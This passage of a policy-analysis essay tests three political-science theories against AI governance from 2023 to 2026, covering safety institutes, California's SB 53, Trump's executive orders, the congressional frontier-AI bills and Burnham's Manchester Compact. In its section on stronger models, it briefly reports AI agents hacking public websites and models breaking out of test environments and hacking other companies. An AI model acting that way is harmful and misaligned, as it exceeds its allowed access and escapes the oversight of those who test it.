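Each government removed "safety" from its institute's name and dropped some of the institute's original work. The British government said its institute would concentrate on security threats and not focus on bias, which had been part of the institute's first testing plans. The US Commerce Department told CAISI to develop voluntary standards with companies and to evaluate both American and foreign models.

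The AI summits continued after 2023, but their focus on safety weakened. The Paris organisers called theirs the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to advertise French nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". The AI Now Institute treats the slogan as a sign that European governments had come to care more about building AI than restraining it.

### The order Trump cancelled and the institute he kept

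A new president from the other party has reasons to cancel a predecessor's order however it came about. Suppose, for illustration, that Trump had an 80 percent chance of cancelling Biden's order under each of the three theories. The cancellation would then not be evidence for any one of them over the others.

The unfinished work is a little more informative. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when Trump took office. Kingdon would expect such a proposal to stall as the policy window closed. Trump could have withdrawn a finished rule too, but doing so would have been slower and easier to challenge in court.

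The American institute's survival is better evidence, because Trump's administration could have closed it. If a hostile president would keep such a body 60 percent of the time after a punctuation and 30 percent of the time after a cascade (again invented numbers), its survival doubles the odds of punctuated equilibrium relative to a cascade. But the institute was not secure. According to Gizmodo, a draft House bill of June 2026 would have written CAISI into law and given it $300 million to evaluate frontier models, which suggests that its supporters doubted it would last without Congress.

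The British institute has done much better, surviving a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in July 2026, when Andy Burnham took office. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the institute tests the most powerful models before release. It was also the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Cavanaugh is a fellow at GovAI, which belongs to the network that had long wanted such an institute. This record counts against the cascade theory but doesn't distinguish between policy windows and punctuated equilibrium.

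### Did officials retreat?

The cascade theory predicts that officials will retreat, and Rishi Sunak is the closest example. In November 2025 he said, "The right thing to do here is not to regulate" (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). Olson thought Sunak's view had "softened considerably".

The change is smaller than it looks, because Sunak had already said in 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate. He also gave a reason, that companies were "working really well" with the London researchers who tested their models. He was defending the voluntary arrangement he had set up. By then he was also advising Microsoft and Anthropic, so his statement is weak evidence of what he would have said in office.

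The AI Now Institute describes a much broader change of tone. Sam Altman called regulation essential in May 2023, and fifteen months later OpenAI opposed a California safety bill. The shift fits the reputational part of a cascade fairly well, but it also fits ordinary commercial interest, because the bill would have imposed actual duties.

The tone had begun to change before Trump's election. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech that presented the government as helping leading AI companies compete with China. A retreat by the Biden administration would be better evidence for a cascade than Trump's reversal. But Biden gave the AI Safety Institute its formal charter that same month, so his officials were strengthening the institution while they talked more about winning the competition with China.

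### From Washington to the states

States kept passing AI laws while the federal government turned away from regulation, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most advanced models to document and review the models' safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then convened a group of experts.

The experts' recommendations led to a milder bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it makes the largest companies publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

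SB 53 fits Kingdon's account because the proposal met resistance and came back in an easier form. It also fits Baumgartner and Jones's, because advocates who were losing in Washington had found another venue. The cascade theory explains it less well, because the law passed when national politicians were competing to sound enthusiastic about AI.

### Did advocates ask for too much?

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that the policy window was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". In Leicht's view, advocates sought rules for dangers that did not yet exist. To interest officials, they needed vivid examples, such as AI that helps terrorists make pathogens, and they lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the risk was still limited. Rules for future dangers also impose paperwork immediately, while any benefit comes later and is hard to see. The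 fights over these rules created an organised opposition that would assemble more quickly next time.

Leicht thought advocates should have put more of their effort into building, funding and protecting the safety institutes, which had met little resistance. An established institute could give trusted advice when the next window opened. Advocates would lose little by waiting if AI caused moderate harms before enormous ones, because the moderate harms would raise awareness anyway.

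One objection is that moderate harms may not come first. Leicht concedes that the argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, and that advocates who saw 2023 as their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

A better reply, which holds however AI develops, is that failed proposals are also preparation. SB 1047 failed, but it led to SB 53, and by 2026 members of Congress could draw on state laws that companies were already following. If advocates had only built institutes, they would have had much less legal text to offer. Leicht was still right about the opposition, since a federal bill of July 2026 would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind.

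### Will later shocks help those who have prepared?

In March 2026 the British think tank Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), which applies similar reasoning to international agreements. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreement nearly impossible until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They therefore recommend writing "off-the-shelf" treaties in advance, giving safety institutes formal powers for emergencies, and setting up private channels between governments.

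They base this on case studies of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The financial crisis led to stricter international rules for banks. From the three cases, they found that responses work best when institutions and expertise already exist.

COVID-19 is an awkward case for Wilkinson and colleagues. The world already had the World Health Organization and many national pandemic plans, yet governments' responses were disjointed. We also can't learn from three cases how often well-prepared people lose. And a crisis helps everyone who has prepared, including companies with a voluntary scheme ready and officials who want military control of AI. Wilkinson and colleagues accept part of this, writing that crises often produce some kind of governance, but not reliably good governance.

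### A second trial in 2026

In June 2026, Trump unexpectedly asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The review was voluntary, and officials could not block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Governments had discussed much the same arrangement at Bletchley.

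Fear of looking complacent is a poor explanation for this order, because in September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

That month several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products threatened human existence. AI agents had also recently hacked into public websites. Solender reported that the warnings had revived existing bipartisan proposals, as Kingdon's account predicts. For example, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on a 2025 bill that would create a federal programme to assess AI systems.

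Congress moved as slowly as friction would suggest. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House then issued an order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) connects this to the White House's preference for working with companies over regulating them. As in 2023, company promises and an executive order came before any law.

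Participants were poor judges of the policy window. In July, Representative Scott Peters said the window was closing, in a statement published by Representative Obernolte's office, but the surge of attention in Congress came about two months later.

### What the new bills took from 2023

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals on frontier AI before Congress by early December: Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft; and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

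| Provision | Proposal in 2026 | Closest version in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | FRONTIER, in its July version | Biden's order |
| Approval before release | MONITOR | Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework |
| Checks by independent organisations | FRONTIER and MONITOR | The audits Altman suggested to the Senate |
| Government evaluators inside companies | SAFE AI | The UK institute's voluntary access to models |
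| Liability for a model's unintended actions | SAFE AI | Hawley's right to sue AI companies |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI | The pause letter, loosely |

Most of these ideas are old, but the drafting is much more precise than Altman's 2023 request for licences. The July version of FRONTIER combined the compute threshold with tests of company size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds were $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers had to hire an independent organisation for continuous checks. The size tests were useful because several companies had by then passed 10²⁶ operations.

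Some of this work had happened in the states. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared an earlier federal draft with the California and New York laws and found only a few notable differences in the definitions, such as a minimum revenue for every developer covered. Proposals for a regulator had also become more modest. Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted an independent oversight body, but a bill in the previous Congress, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, put the office inside the Commerce Department, as all three of the newer proposals do. An office in an existing department is easier to accept than a new agency, so the change looks like softening up, though the later drafters may have reached the same answer independently.

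The limits on capability growth are the newest part. At the 2023 hearing, senators dismissed a pause with almost no discussion. The SAFE AI draft, which has a Republican sponsor, would let CAISI require companies to stay within set limits on how quickly capabilities increase.

AI company insiders had helped to make this respectable. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The office of Rep. Whitesides describes another bill, on monitoring AI that improves itself, as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*.

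OpenAI also emailed congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP. The company changed its position between 2023 and 2024, so sceptics may reasonably wait to see whether it supports a binding bill that is close to passing.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

According to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself before he took office. By 22 September, he wanted to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

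*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out the plan for a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. The Compact has four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is being used for good. Governments had already endorsed much of this at Bletchley, but the Compact puts more emphasis on control and on reporting incidents quickly. It is still only an aim, and it would apparently be another voluntary agreement unless governments make it binding.

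Like Sunak, Burnham also has a diplomatic motive, and he presents Britain as an honest broker. In Kingdon's terms, a G20 presidency is a scheduled window, so officials could plan for it.

The AI Security Institute's part in this is the best evidence since 2023 for punctuated equilibrium. It briefed Burnham on the growing risks, published its letter at his request, and will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. It warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). One prime minister created the institute during a burst of attention, and it was now helping to put AI on another's agenda. It also has an interest in AI staying there, since the latest budget put another £500 million into a group of programmes that includes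 testing frontier AI.

### Do stronger models explain the renewed attention?

By 2026 the models had become much more capable and had started to cause trouble, which may explain why politicians returned to AI without any need for the three theories. Politicians gave this reason themselves. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts". In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Representative Sara Jacobs complained of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Burnham thought AI tools had probably enabled a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry.

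This explains attention better than a cascade does. Loss of control was only a forecast in 2023, but by 2026 people could point to incidents. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about the existential threat "for years", so warnings alone had evidently not been enough. Trump's June order also came before the employees' warnings in September.

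Alarm still seems to have affected the timing. The new bipartisan efforts in Congress appeared in the week after the employees spoke out, and Representative Don Beyer, a SAFE AI sponsor, cited both incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". A cascade may therefore have amplified a reaction supported by good evidence.

The growing capability of AI models explains much less about what governments proposed. The same incidents preceded a voluntary accord at the White House, a licensing bill in the Senate and a diplomatic plan in London. To explain those differences, we need to know which proposals were ready and which institutions could act. A late response to growing capability would also fit punctuated equilibrium.

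Unlike in 2023, the political stream is also about to change. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, according to Hashim and colleagues, although Trump can still veto what they pass. Unenacted bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of FRONTIER and MONITOR will have to reintroduce them. If Kingdon is right, having finished text ready in January should give them an advantage over anyone who starts writing then.
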